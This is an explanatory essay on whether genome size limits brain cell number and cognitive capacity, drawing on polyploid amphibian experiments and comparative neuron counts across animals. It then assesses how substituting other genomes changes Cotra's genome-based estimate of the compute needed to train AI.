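Species differ in many ways besides genome size, so a comparison of species cannot show that DNA causes the differences in their brains. Experimenters can avoid this problem by comparing siblings with different numbers of chromosome sets. In *Maintenance of Normal Structure in Heteroploid Salamander Larvae* (1945), Gerhard Fankhauser described eastern newt larvae that had between one and five sets instead of the usual two. The area of the nuclei in their tail fin cells rose almost in proportion to the number of sets, so a larva with five sets had nuclei with more than twice the normal area. Polyploid plants often grow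 into giants, but young larvae with two to five sets were all about the same size, because those with larger cells had fewer of them.

In the walls of kidney tubules, which are one cell thick, the large cells became flatter, so the walls kept their normal thickness. The retinas of larvae with five sets of chromosomes, however, were thinner than normal, which Fankhauser thought might be temporary. At 40 days, a larva with five sets had two rows of cells in the layer of the retina that sends signals to the brain, while a normal larva had three or four. At 50 days, the larva with five sets had one row and the normal larva had two or three.

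He left open how well organs built from fewer, larger cells would work. A decade later he studied this question in the brain with Vernon, Frank and Slack. For *Effect of size and number of brain cells on learning in larvae* (1955), they trained newt larvae in a water maze, and the polyploid larvae did worse than the normal ones. In 1957 Vernon and Butsch found that salamanders with four sets of chromosomes also did worse on tests of learning and retention.

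This is the most direct evidence that extra DNA reduces cognitive capacity, but it is thin. Each study was a two-page report in *Science*, and an animal can do badly in a maze for reasons other than poor learning. Polyploid amphibians tend to be less active, and in a 2017 study polyploid *Ambystoma* salamanders covered less distance on a treadmill than diploid ones. A larva that swims slowly or reluctantly takes longer to finish a maze and gets less practice in the same time. Counting wrong turns instead of seconds would reduce this problem, but a larva with a thinner retina might also see the maze less clearly. Fankhauser had also found that larvae with four or five sets of chromosomes grow slowly and metamorphose late, so a polyploid and a diploid of the same age may not be equally mature.

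The polyploids had fewer and larger neurons, so even if they did learn more slowly, the maze results cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

### Triploid tadpoles

Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Ploidy and neuron size impact nervous system development and function in Xenopus*, examined neurons in the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. Soon after fertilisation, a frog egg normally expels one of its mother's two remaining sets of chromosomes in a tiny cell called a polar body. To prevent this, Liu's team put half of each clutch in an ice bath for 15 minutes, starting 13 minutes after fertilisation. The resulting tadpoles had two sets from the mother and one from the father, or 54 chromosomes instead of 36.

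To measure whole neurons, the team made scattered cells in the living brain produce a fluorescent protein, then reconstructed each cell in three dimensions. Earlier work had mostly measured cell bodies, without the long branches that connect neurons to each other. The team reconstructed 26 forebrain neurons from diploid tadpoles and 17 from triploids.

| Measure | Triploid compared with diploid |
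|---|---|
| DNA per nucleus | 1.5 times |
| Volume of a neuron | About 1.5 times |
| Total length of a neuron's branches | Nearly 2 times |
| Surface area of a neuron | 1.65 times |
| Cells in the brain | About two thirds |
| Brain size | Slightly larger |
| Gene expression in the brain | Almost the same |
| Swimming speed in the first second after a vibration | Faster |
| Cruising speed a minute or more later | Slower |

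The larger cell volume and lower cell number nearly cancel out (1.5 × 2/3 = 1), which explains why the brains differed so little in size. The triploid brains had fewer cells because they produced fewer. They contained less than half as many dividing cells as diploid brains, and the proportion of dying cells was no higher.

The triploid brain had two thirds as many neurons, but the sampled neurons had nearly twice the branch length each. Their branches were on average no thicker, and the branching pattern was no more elaborate. If the sampled neurons are typical, the triploid brain would have about 30 per cent more wiring in total. It is unknown whether that wiring makes more connections. The sample is also biased towards small neurons, because the microscope could not follow branches that ran far from the cell body.

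Unstimulated triploid brains seemed more active than diploid ones. Liu's team stained 27 diploid and 26 triploid brains for the activated form of ERK, a protein that cells switch on when calcium flows in, as it does when a neuron fires. The triploids had more activated ERK in the forebrain, midbrain and hindbrain. After repeated vibration, the level rose in diploids, but the triploids' small increase was not statistically significant. Activated ERK is an indirect measure of neural activity, and only electrical recordings could show what the neurons were doing differently.

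Liu's team placed six diploid and six triploid sibling tadpoles in adjacent dishes, shook the dishes briefly and filmed the tadpoles for two minutes. From the fifth day after fertilisation, fewer triploids than diploids swam for the whole two minutes. The team did not examine the muscles closely, but they think weak muscles are an unlikely cause because the triploids could swim faster than their diploid siblings just after the shaking. In the wild, a faster startle could be an advantage.

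Because of the old maze results, Liu's team also tested for learning. They repeated the shock seven times in one session, with three minutes of rest after each recording, and found no difference between the two groups. But neither group's speed changed over the seven rounds. An animal that learns to ignore a harmless shock should react less and less. Even the diploids did not, so the test could not show whether triploids learn less well, and its result does not contradict the maze studies.

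Another weakness of the design is that the diploid siblings never went into the ice bath, so some of the differences might come from the cold shock. The triploids developed at a normal rate into normal-looking frogs, and their neuron volumes closely matched the increase in DNA, so the cold probably did not cause the main anatomical changes. Its effect on a trait as sensitive as swimming speed is harder to rule out. Chilling the diploid controls at a stage when the cold no longer adds chromosomes would show whether the cold shock itself had an effect.

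### What an extra set of chromosomes isolates

A triploid tadpole has 50% more DNA than its diploid sibling but almost no new sequence, because its third set of chromosomes is a second version of the mother's genome that differs from the first at only a small fraction of positions. New sequence therefore cannot explain a consistent difference between triploids and diploids, but the quantity of DNA can. These experiments are valuable for the larger question mainly because they separate quantity from sequence, which comparisons between species always mix.

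The grey treefrog *Hyla versicolor* has four sets of chromosomes, and its close relative *Hyla chrysoscelis* has two. Gerhardt, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Anuran Vocal Communication*, found that the four-set species has significantly fewer neurons in its brain. When researchers gave *H. chrysoscelis* a third set of its own chromosomes, the frogs' cells grew larger, and the timing of their mating calls changed, as did the call timing they responded to. The amount of DNA alone can evidently change an animal's behavior. However, these changes affect which signal a frog prefers and do not make it better or worse at solving problems.

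Polyploidy is still an imperfect stand-in for the giant genomes of salamanders and lungfishes. An extra chromosome set adds another copy of every gene, so the number of gene copies rises in proportion to cell volume. A genome that grows through transposable elements still has two copies of each gene, but in a much larger cell. At ten times the usual volume, each copy would have to supply ten times as much cell, unless the cell needed less of the gene's product for its size. Polyploids avoid this problem, so studies of them may underestimate the burden of a giant genome. The rotifers provide a check because they differ mainly in the amount of repetitive DNA rather than the number of chromosome sets, and they too develop more slowly with more DNA.

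### From one and a half times to ten times

The tadpole experiment increased DNA content by half, but an axolotl has ten times as much DNA as a human. Among lungless salamanders, species with about five times as much DNA have cell bodies about six times as large, so the effect does not seem to level off over that range. If the same relationship held for a tenfold difference in DNA, neurons would be at least ten times as large, and a brain of fixed size would have at most a tenth as many.

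Brain size varies so much among vertebrates that it can easily make up for a tenfold increase in cell size. *Bolitoglossa* has almost five times as much DNA as *Desmognathus* but only 6 per cent fewer visual neurons, because its brain is larger and more densely packed. If human brain cells were ten times as large and the brain kept its present volume, it would have about 8.6 billion neurons instead of roughly 86 billion, which is still more than a rhesus monkey has.

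That calculation leaves out development, which may be the more serious obstacle. The cells that produce neurons would need nearly as many rounds of division, and each round would take longer. An embryo could spend more time growing its brain, or stop early with a simpler one, as salamanders seem to have done. Nobody knows whether a brain with as many cells as a human's could develop from a 32 Gb genome.

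Larger neurons are not always worse. Liu's team cite a 2018 study in which people with larger pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, had higher IQ scores. Average neuron mass has also tended to increase as mammalian brains have grown. But in those cases the neurons became larger for reasons unrelated to genome size. Birds fit the nucleotypic view better, since their relative brain size falls as their genomes and cells get larger. Overall, the effect of DNA content on cell size is very well established, its effect on brain anatomy in amphibians is well supported, and its effect on cognitive capacity is plausible but nearly untested.

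### Why large genomes persist

If large genomes burden the brain, selection should remove the excess DNA. Roth and colleagues considered two reasons why it has not. One is that the excess is selfish DNA, in which case the genome grew for reasons unrelated to the brain and the brain has to adapt to it. The compensations in *Thorius* and *Hydromantes* fit this account, since they seem to correct a problem.

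Large cells should also save energy, because they have less surface for their volume and so less outer membrane to maintain. Henryk Szarski proposed in 1983 that this gives animals with large genomes a "frugal" way of life, suited to long periods without food. The laboratory that made the triploid tadpoles reported in an earlier study, published in 2023, that triploid *Xenopus* have a lower metabolic rate, and attributed this to their smaller total cell surface. The brain probably does not save energy in this way, because a triploid brain, with 1.65 times the surface per neuron and two thirds as many neurons, would have about 10 per cent more neuronal membrane.

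A low metabolic rate might also make a large genome less harmful. Itgen, Natalie and colleagues examined the hearts and livers of salamanders with different genome sizes. Species with more DNA had less muscle in the heart's main pumping chamber, but the researchers suspected that this does little harm to animals that need little oxygen. Perhaps a large genome also does little harm to the brain of an animal that sits still and waits for insects.

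*Genomic and transcriptomic insights into molecular basis of sexually dimorphic nuptial spines*, a study of a frog genome, notes that genome size in frogs is closely tied to the rate of development, and that selection should shrink genomes wherever embryos and tadpoles have to grow quickly. Frogs that breed in pools that soon dry up are an example. Selection for fast development could therefore shrink a frog's genome and increase the number of neurons in its brain, even if being cleverer gave the frog no advantage.

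## Do animals with larger genomes have greater cognitive capacity?

The explanations of genome size make different predictions about cognition. If a longer genome held more of the instructions for a brain, animals with more DNA would tend to be cleverer. If most of the extra DNA is junk, genome size should not predict cognition. If extra DNA burdens a brain by enlarging its cells, the cleverest animals should tend to have small genomes for their kind.

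Biologists have genome sizes for thousands of animal species and neuron counts for a few hundred, but have rarely given the same behavioural test to more than a few dozen. Most of the evidence therefore relates genome size to neuron number or brain size, and only indirectly to what animals can do.

### Birds and mammals

Birds have smaller genomes than any other group of land vertebrates. Their genomes range from 1 picogram (about 1 Gb) in the cut-throat finch to 2.2 in the ostrich, with an average of 1.4 (Kretschmer, Ferguson-Smith and de Oliveira, 2018, *Karyotype Evolution in Birds*). Mammal genomes range from 1.7 to 8.4 picograms. The average bird genome is less than half the size of the human genome.

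Some birds do very well on cognitive tests despite having small genomes. Rössler and Auersperg (2022), in *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, describe an experiment with Griffin, a grey parrot who had learned that tokens stood for pieces of cashew. The experimenters left a cup with a few tokens within his reach and moved a cup with more tokens out of reach. If he touched the near cup, he got the smaller number of nuts, and if he waited for an unpredictable time, he got the larger. He usually waited, sometimes for 15 minutes. He seldom waited when the fuller cup was within reach, so he was not simply slow to act. Crows perform about as well as some primates, according to the *NSF Workshop Report* on measuring animal intelligence, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* makes a stronger claim for ravens.

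Neuron counts make these abilities less surprising. Olkowicz and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, found that the brains of parrots and songbirds (a group that includes crows) contain on average twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. Crows and parrots also have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium, the outer part of the forebrain, which in mammals includes the cerebral cortex, than primates do. The large species have at least as many forebrain neurons as primates with much bigger brains. A blue-and-yellow macaw has about 3.1 billion neurons in its whole brain and a squirrel monkey about 3.2 billion, though the macaw's brain weighs about two thirds as much and its genome is less than half as long.

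Mammals have larger genomes than birds and also have the highest neuron counts, with 86 billion in humans and about 257 billion in the African elephant. Body size explains much of the difference. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* reports that body size accounts for 78 to 82 per cent of the variation among mammals in the number of forebrain neurons, and about 90 per cent among primates. Flying birds could not carry a brain as heavy as an elephant's. Most of the elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, so a total count can exaggerate how many neurons an animal has available for learning and planning.

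Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, counted neurons in 107 reptiles and 37 birds and added earlier counts to cover 251 species of reptiles, birds and mammals. On average, birds have 21 times as many neurons as a reptile of the same body mass would, and mammals have 20 times as many. The Asian water monitor, a lizard of nearly four kilograms, has about as many as a 44-gram king quail. A 90-kilogram Nile crocodile has half as many as a goldcrest, a bird that weighs less than five grams.

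Kverková's team found only four major increases in neuron number relative to body size in over 300 million years. They occurred at the origin of birds, at the origin of mammals, in the core land birds (hawks, owls, falcons, songbirds and parrots), and in monkeys and apes. These increases did not coincide with increases in genome size, as they should have if more DNA made room for more neurons. The University of Guelph's *Birds Pack Smaller Genomes, More Brainpower for Flight* (2018) reports fossil evidence that genomes were already shrinking in the dinosaurs that gave rise to birds. Mammals made a similar gain in neurons but have larger genomes than birds. Monkeys and apes have about as much DNA as other mammals.

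Kverková's team suggest that warm blood made it easier for animals to evolve more neurons. Neurons use energy even at rest, and an animal that already burns a lot of energy to stay warm can add them with a smaller percentage increase in its total energy use. The naked mole-rat, a mammal with a low metabolic rate and poor control of its temperature, fits this idea because the density of neurons in its forebrain is close to that of reptiles.

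### Wrasses, octopuses and honeybees

Tool use has evolved in fish too. Estienne, Simion and colleagues (2024), in *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes*, studied wrasses, a family of reef fish. The wrasse *Choerodon anchorago* carries a shellfish in its jaws to a suitable rock or coral and slams it against the surface until it breaks. Some captive wrasses of another species do the same with food pellets too large to swallow, so the behaviour is not a fixed response to shells.

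Sequenced wrasse genomes run from roughly 0.6 to 1.2 Gb, at most about 40 per cent of the length of the human genome. The brown trout genome is about 2.4 Gb. In Estienne's sample, trout averaged 177 grams and about 101 million brain cells, while three wrasses of ordinary size from the genus *Choerodon* averaged 23 grams and 146 million. The wrasses therefore had more brain cells than trout that weighed almost eight times as much and probably had genomes at least twice as long. One unusually large *Choerodon* had 302 million, nearly as many as a rat, in a brain 2.6 times lighter. These counts include supporting cells, so the numbers of neurons are lower.

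Cell number doesn't seem to distinguish the wrasses from the other fish, however. Their forebrain makes up 24 per cent of the brain's mass, against 15 per cent in the other fish, but it does not hold a significantly larger share of the brain's cells. The extra mass is mostly fibres, which a ranking by neuron number would not reflect. Thick bundles connect the pallium to the inferior lobe, a structure that land vertebrates do not have, and Estienne's team found no such bundles in trout or zebrafish.

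The octopus has about 500 million neurons and a genome of 2.7 Gb, close in length to the human genome. Octopuses learn to tell shapes apart and to open jars, and one species carries coconut shell halves to hide under. The honeybee has fewer than a million neurons and a genome of about 0.24 Gb, yet bees can learn a rule such as "choose the one that matches" and apply it to patterns they have never seen, and they direct their nestmates to food by dancing. The brown grasshopper has about 75 times as much DNA as the honeybee but is not known to have comparable abilities, though researchers have not tested it as thoroughly.

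### Ranking ten animals

The octopus has far more DNA and far more neurons than the honeybee. A rank correlation can test whether the two increase together across more species. The table ranks ten animals by genome size and by neuron number, with rank 1 for the smallest. The parrot figures are from the Animal Genome Size Database's *Detailed Record for Psittacus erithacus*, the grey parrot, and *Detailed Record for Cacatua galerita*, the sulphur-crested cockatoo.

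| Animal | Genome size (Gb) | Neurons | Genome rank | Neuron rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode | 0.10 | 302 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fruit fly | 0.18 | 140,000 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Honeybee | 0.24 | Under 1 million | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Chicken | 1.22 | 221 million | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Grey parrot | 1.26 | 1.57 billion | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Sulphur-crested cockatoo | 1.35 | 2.12 billion | 6 | 9 | 9 |
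| Ostrich | 2.15 | 1.62 billion | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Mouse | 2.6 | 71 million | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Octopus | 2.7 | 500 million | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Human | 3 | 86 billion | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With n animals and a difference in rank d for each, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 40) / (10 × 99) ≈ 0.76.

A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. If these were ten independent observations, chance would produce a correlation this far from zero less than 2 per cent of the time, so the result would be statistically significant by the usual standard.

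But the correlation depends almost entirely on which animals are in the list. The nematode, the fly and the bee are small invertebrates with short genomes and few neurons, and they rank lowest on both scales. Without them, the differences in rank stay the same, so Σd² is still 40, but n falls to 7 and the correlation drops to 0.29. Without the human as well, it is −0.14.

The list also leaves out the animals with the largest genomes. According to Kverková and colleagues, researchers have counted the brain neurons of only two amphibian species. The lungless salamander *Hydromantes*, with its 75 Gb genome, has so few visual neurons that its total is almost certainly below the mouse's 71 million. Adding it to the seven animals from chicken to human gives it the highest genome rank and the lowest neuron rank, and changes the correlation from 0.29 to −0.14. Any list limited to species with published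 neuron counts will tend to leave out the largest genomes, which makes a positive correlation more likely.

### Why related species are not independent data

The chicken, the ostrich and the two parrots all have short genomes, at least partly because they inherited them from the same ancestor, so they are not four separate pieces of evidence about the effects of short genomes.

Ancestry can also hide or reverse a trend. For example, three related species might have genome sizes of 1, 2 and 3 and cognitive scores of 3, 2 and 1, while three species from another group have genome sizes of 4, 5 and 6 and scores of 6, 5 and 4. The correlation between genome size and score is −1 within each group but +0.54 across all six species, because the group with larger genomes happens to score higher overall.

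A phylogenetic regression deals with this by using the family tree. An ordinary regression fits a line, cognition = a + b × genome size, by choosing a and b to make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible, where a species' error is its distance above or below the line. This treats the errors as unrelated. A phylogenetic regression assumes instead that two species will have similar errors in proportion to the share of their evolutionary history that they have in common. It minimises

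eᵀ V⁻¹ e

where e is the list of errors and V is a table with the shared fraction of history for every pair of species.

Suppose two close relatives share 90 per cent of their history. If both lie one unit above the line, an ordinary regression adds 2 to the total it minimises. A phylogenetic regression adds about 1.05, so the pair counts for little more than one species. If one lies a unit above the line and the other a unit below, the ordinary regression still adds 2, but the phylogenetic one adds 20, because relatives that close would rarely differ so much. The phylogenetic result therefore depends mostly on differences between close relatives and little on differences between whole groups.

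Many versions also estimate a number between 0 and 1, called λ, that scales how strongly relatives resemble each other. When λ is 0, the method is an ordinary regression, and when λ is 1, it treats the errors as having drifted randomly, with differences building up steadily after two lineages separate.

The correction often removes most of the association found in an ordinary regression, as it did for population size and genome size. *Large Genomes Are Associated With Greater Cell Size* similarly reports that four features of form in a genus of microscopic algae correlated with genome size in ordinary regressions. After correction, only cell size did, and it accounted for about 26 per cent of the variation.

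### Parrots and other birds

Biologists have studied genomes and brains together most closely in birds. In 2009 Chandler Andrews and Ryan Gregory measured genome size, cell size and brain size relative to body mass in 54 species of parrots and cockatoos from 24 genera. The species with smaller genomes had relatively larger brains. *Bird Brains and Genome Sizes*, an Oxford University Press exercise for students based on their paper, asks whether genome size should be linked more strongly or more weakly to the number of brain cells than to brain size. If DNA acts through cell size, the link to cell number should be stronger, because brain size does not measure how many cells fit into a given volume.

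The correlation can't show whether smaller genomes enabled some parrots to have larger brains. A large brain uses a lot of energy, which may favour saving energy elsewhere, including on DNA, so the influence could run from the brain to the genome. Flight is another possible cause. *Genome size variation in parrots* reports that weak fliers have larger genomes than strong fliers, and a way of life that requires strong flight might select for both a small genome and a capable brain. Relative brain size can also increase because the body shrinks. Rössler and Auersperg cite evidence that parrots evolved their large relative brain size this way, while crows enlarged both body and brain.

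Measurement error limits what we can conclude from differences this small. The Animal Genome Size Database lists 1.29 picograms for the grey parrot from Andrews and Gregory's work, and 1.33, 1.40 and 1.46 from other measurements. The *Detailed Record for Nymphicus hollandicus* lists 1.28 picograms for the cockatiel from the same study, along with 1.45 and 1.46. Figures for a single species therefore differ by up to 14 per cent. In Andrews and Gregory's figures, the two species have practically identical genome sizes, although the grey parrot has more than three times as many neurons as the cockatiel.

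Gregory later compared genome size with the density of brain cells instead of brain size. In *Genome size and brain cell density in birds* (2018), he combined his genome sizes with cell counts that Olkowicz's team had made in 28 species, and found that birds with smaller genomes have more cells per gram of brain. The University of Guelph quotes him as surprised at how strong the relationship was. It gives the example of the zebra finch, which has a small genome and about three times as many brain cells per gram as the emu, which has a relatively large one.

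Density is a misleading measure of capacity, though. The emu's brain has only about 130 million cells per gram, but it weighs about 22 grams and so has nearly 3 billion in all, while the finch's half-gram brain has about 0.2 billion. Kverková and colleagues note that density falls predictably as brains get larger, so it has to be compared with what is normal for a brain of that mass. Larger birds also tend to have larger genomes, so genome size and density could be linked because big birds have big brains, whether or not DNA affects how densely neurons are packed. Comparing birds with brains of equal mass would separate the two explanations.

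Genome size can't have a very large effect on neuron number in birds. The longest bird genome is a little over twice the length of the shortest, so if cell volume is proportional to DNA content, genome size could change the number of neurons in a brain of fixed volume by a factor of about two. By comparison, neuron counts in birds vary 39-fold, from about 80 million in the king quail to 3.1 billion in the macaw.

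The largest bird sample also gives little support to a positive relationship between genome size and cognitive capacity. In *Genome size versus geographic range size in birds*, Grzywacz and Skórka (2021) asked why some birds have larger ranges than others. They expected birds with larger ranges to have larger genomes and larger brains, which might help them cope with varied conditions. They used a phylogenetic regression, with genome sizes for 637 species and brain masses for 311 of them.

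Among the 311 bird species, each additional picogram of DNA was associated with about 16.5 million square kilometres of additional range (standard error 5.8 million, P = 0.005). Birds differ by only tenths of a picogram, and a difference of 0.1 picograms corresponds to 1.65 million square kilometres. The whole model explained only 6 per cent of the variation in range. Relative brain mass had no detectable effect (P = 0.81), although it should have accounted for some of the association if large genomes helped birds to spread by making them cleverer. This null result is fragile, because relative brain mass did have a positive effect on range when Grzywacz and Skórka repeated the analysis on a newer family tree with 254 species.

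Brain size is also an imperfect proxy for behaviour in birds. Rössler and Auersperg cite a survey in which the birds that most often invent new ways of feeding have larger brains and more neurons in the pallium. This pattern can disappear within a single genus. *Brains, tools, innovation and biogeography in crows and ravens* found no relationship between brain size and tool use (P = 0.67) or innovation (P = 0.69) after correcting for shared ancestry, apparently because all crows and ravens have about the same brain size relative to their bodies.

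### Rodents, bats and dogs

The largest mammalian genome belongs to a rodent, the red viscacha rat of the Argentine desert, which has 8.4 picograms of DNA, about 2.7 times the human amount. Sequencing suggests that its genome grew through a buildup of repeated DNA, rather than by doubling as biologists first thought. The animal weighs about 100 grams, and rodents of about that size or somewhat larger have at most a few hundred million neurons, so its brain probably has hundreds of times fewer neurons than a human brain. The grey short-tailed opossum also has more DNA than a human, at 3.5 Gb, and its brain weighs about a gram.

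Bats have the smallest genomes of any mammals. The bent-wing bat's genome is about 1.7 picograms, and it has 56 million neurons, somewhat fewer than a mouse has. Parrots and bats probably both have small genomes because flight favours small cells, which exchange gases quickly. Since parrots have many neurons and this bat has few, a small genome does not by itself produce a brain with many neurons. A study that pooled birds with bats would find a weaker negative trend between genome size and neuron count than a study of parrots alone.

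Neuron number can also differ greatly between animals whose genomes are nearly the same size. Chimpanzees have about 28 billion neurons and humans 86 billion. Even within one species, researchers have counted 2.5 billion neurons in a Chihuahua and 4.4 billion in a Transylvanian hound.

The method used for the parrots would work less well on mammals, because relative brain size is a poorer predictor of their neuron numbers. Kverková's team used phylogenetic regressions to test whether species with relatively large brains also have more neurons than usual for a brain of that mass.

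| Group | t statistic (degrees of freedom) | P | λ | Approximate share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 6.01 (63) | Under 0.001 | 0.52 | 36% |
| Reptiles | 3.74 (108) | Under 0.001 | 0.37 | 11% |
| Mammals | 1.15 (74) | 0.25 | 0.96 | 2% |

The last column is calculated as t² / (t² + degrees of freedom). In birds, relative brain size and relative density rise together, so a large brain for the body usually means a disproportionately large number of neurons. In mammals as a whole they do not, though in primates alone they do (t = 2.77 with 9 degrees of freedom, P = 0.02). So even if a study found no relationship between genome size and relative brain size in mammals, genome size could still be related to neuron number.

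### What would settle the question

These comparisons don't let us predict from genome size which of two animals with brains has the greater cognitive capacity. If there is a positive relationship, it is weak enough that the mouse, the macaw and the viscacha rat don't fit it. The evidence for a negative relationship is stronger within some groups, mainly parrots and, for brain anatomy, amphibians. But the parrot result is about brain size, and studies have hardly tested cognition itself.

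The most useful addition would be neuron counts for salamanders and lungfishes, which have the largest genomes of any animals and are nearly absent from the data. Behavioural tests are even scarcer. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* is a good example of how to collect and use them. It pools results from hundreds of individuals in dozens of species on one skill, telling a larger quantity from a smaller one, and fits them with a phylogenetic model. Of the brain measures and other abilities tested, neuron density and general cognitive ability best predicted this skill. Adding genome size to such a model would be easy, since the figures already exist for many species. The model would also need to include body mass and metabolic rate, because both are related to genome size and to brains.

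The main obstacle is testing enough species. A study needs about 85 independent observations to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Related species are not fully independent, so the study would need more than 85 of them. Comparing pairs of close relatives would take fewer species. Researchers could choose two salamander species of similar size and habits whose genomes differ severalfold, test both on the same learning task, count their forebrain neurons, and repeat this in other branches of the salamander evolutionary tree. If no two pairs share a branch of the tree, each provides one independent comparison. With ten pairs, the species with more DNA would have to do worse in at least nine, or better in at least nine, for the result to be unlikely by chance.

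## What differences in genome size do to the genome anchor

The effect of genome size variation on the genome anchor depends on what genome length is used to measure. Genome length limits how much sequence information an animal can inherit. Some people have also expected species with longer genomes to have more complex bodies or minds, and Cotra used genome length to estimate the number of parameters in an AI model. The C-value enigma doesn't affect the limit, but it contradicts the expectation that longer genomes go with greater complexity. It also weakens Cotra's estimate, which assumes that the human genome is roughly full of useful information.

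### The ceiling

The human genome can hold at most 750 megabytes of information. The onion's 4-gigabyte genome doesn't change that limit, because a species' limit depends only on its own genome. Junk DNA doesn't invalidate the limit either. If nine tenths of the human genome is useless, people inherit far less than 750 megabytes of useful information, so the limit is loose but still correct.

The brain's complexity is also consistent with the ceiling. *A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (2022) separates the information needed to describe a structure from the minimum needed to generate it. Its example is the Julia set, a fractal with detail at every scale. Nobody could write down every point, but the rule that generates the set fits on one line: take a number, square it, add a constant and repeat. The genome's length limits only the information needed to generate the brain, so a full description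 of the brain can be longer than the genome.

*Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning* (2015) uses genome size as an upper limit, much as Kurzweil did, and concludes that the algorithm for general intelligence must be simple compared with modern software. Its guess is that perhaps 10 per cent of the gene-producing DNA has anything to do with intelligence. If that DNA includes only protein-coding sequence, which takes up about 11 megabytes at most, the guess leaves about one megabyte. That is surely too low, since it ignores the DNA that regulates genes. But the argument needs only the upper limit, and its conclusion concerns the size of the algorithm, not the computation needed to find it.

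### The yardstick

Genome length fails as a measure of cognitive capacity because it can differ greatly between animals with similar brains and can be similar in animals with very different brains, such as mice and humans.

*Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) predicts that as species come to rely more on experience and less on inherited behaviour, their nervous systems should become more complex relative to what their genomes can hold. The nematode and the human fit this prediction. A table showing whether each pair of the worm's neurons is connected would take up about 0.05 per cent of its genome's capacity, whereas a list of the human brain's connections would need about 600,000 times the capacity of the human genome.

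Genome length contributes almost nothing to that contrast, though. The human genome is 30 times as long as the worm's, while the human wiring list is about 40 billion times as long. If humans had the 91 Gb genome of the South American lungfish, their wiring list would still be 20,000 times their genome's capacity. The ratio mostly measures wiring, which anyone comparing brains could use directly.

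### Replacing the human genome with others

Cotra's formula makes it easy to see how much the choice of genome matters. Keep the model's speed F at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and the horizon H at five years, or 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, and set K and α to 1. Each data point then costs 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the model needs one data point per parameter, so the total is

training FLOP = 1.6 × 10²⁴ × genome length in bytes.

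| Genome | Bytes, taken as parameters | Training FLOP | Relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pufferfish | 1 × 10⁸ | 1.6 × 10³² | 0.13 |
| Human | 7.5 × 10⁸ | 1.2 × 10³³ | 1 |
| Onion | 4 × 10⁹ | 6.4 × 10³³ | 5 |
| South American lungfish | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ | 3.7 × 10³⁴ | 30 |

All of these fall well within Cotra's range, which extends three orders of magnitude on either side of her parameter count, from 750,000 to 750 billion parameters. That range covers almost every eukaryote with a known genome size. The fork fern's genome, at 40 billion bytes, is nearly twenty times smaller than the top of the range. The smallest genome, that of the parasite *Encephalitozoon intestinalis*, is 650,000 bytes, slightly below the bottom.

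The differences are even smaller with Cotra's central value for α, about 0.8. Using the pufferfish genome then lowers the estimate to about a fifth of the human figure, and using the lungfish genome raises it about 15-fold. A 30-fold increase in the estimate would move the forecast date back about 2.7 years if effective computation grows 3.6-fold a year, as she expected, and about 1.4 years at the 10.7-fold rate that analysts later observed.

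Other choices in the calculation matter as much. Counting one parameter per base pair instead of one per byte would multiply the human figure by 4, almost as much as switching to the onion genome would. Counting only the constrained part of the human genome, 60 to 80 megabytes, would reduce it to about the pufferfish's figure. The horizon, H, could matter more. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI systems probably will not need horizons of years, because most human projects take less than a year or divide into parts that do. Shortening H from five years to one month would cut the estimate about 60-fold, twice the effect of switching to the lungfish genome.

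So a different genome would not give an answer far from the anchor's. But the argument gives no reason to treat 7.5 × 10⁸ as an estimate. The human genome is the obvious choice, rather than an onion's, because humans have the ability in question and onions have no brain. That is a good reason to use the human genome's size as a ceiling, but it isn't enough for an estimate, since the recipe for a human brain might fill most of the genome or a thousandth of it.

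Genome length would be a reasonable estimate of the genetic information a species needs if selection trimmed away the rest. Selection may come close to doing this in some microbes with enormous populations, but it does not in vertebrates. A pufferfish's genome has 0.4 billion base pairs and a lungfish's has 91 billion, yet both animals have a backbone, eyes, a brain and instincts for feeding and breeding. The genetic information they share must fit in the pufferfish's 100 megabytes, so the lungfish's 23 gigabytes overstate it by a factor of at least 230. Humans could be anywhere between those extremes, and the length of their genome does not show where.

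### The same substitution in Cotra's preferred reading

In Cotra's preferred reading, the genome's length sets only the share of data points that are long, about 1 in 400,000 for the human genome. If each long data point lasts five years and the rest last a second or so, the average over all data points is about 400 seconds, or 7 minutes. The average is about a minute with the pufferfish genome and about three and a half hours with the lungfish genome.

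Cotra considered other guesses for the mixture that can be compared with these averages. One was that a fixed share of the data, perhaps 1 or 10 per cent, has to be long. If those data points are five years long, the average is 18 days or six months. Another was that the number of data points falls steadily as the horizon gets longer. This gives an average of 15 minutes to 4.4 years, depending on whether each step up in length takes 80 or 20 per cent of the remaining data. The human genome implies a shorter average than any of these.

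Cotra gave an argument for such a small share. Imagine a simulated creature that must learn to control a complicated body and gets a reward only if it then moves left for 10,000 steps. Learning to move takes many parameters but gives quick feedback, while the long-range lesson, to keep going left, is trivial. If real tasks are like this, a model needs few long data points. Cotra suggested that the genome's small size is a hint that there is relatively little to learn over horizons of years.

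This is the best use of the genome in her report, because it comes close to treating genome length as an upper limit. Selection cannot have stored more than 750 megabytes of sequence in the human genome about what works over a lifetime. Someone who accepts the conversion from bytes to long data points could therefore take 7.5 × 10⁸ as the most that a model should need. The evidence on junk DNA would then lower that limit, and the larger genomes of species such as lungfish would not raise it. The conversion itself still has no support from biology.

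### The smallest genome with a given ability

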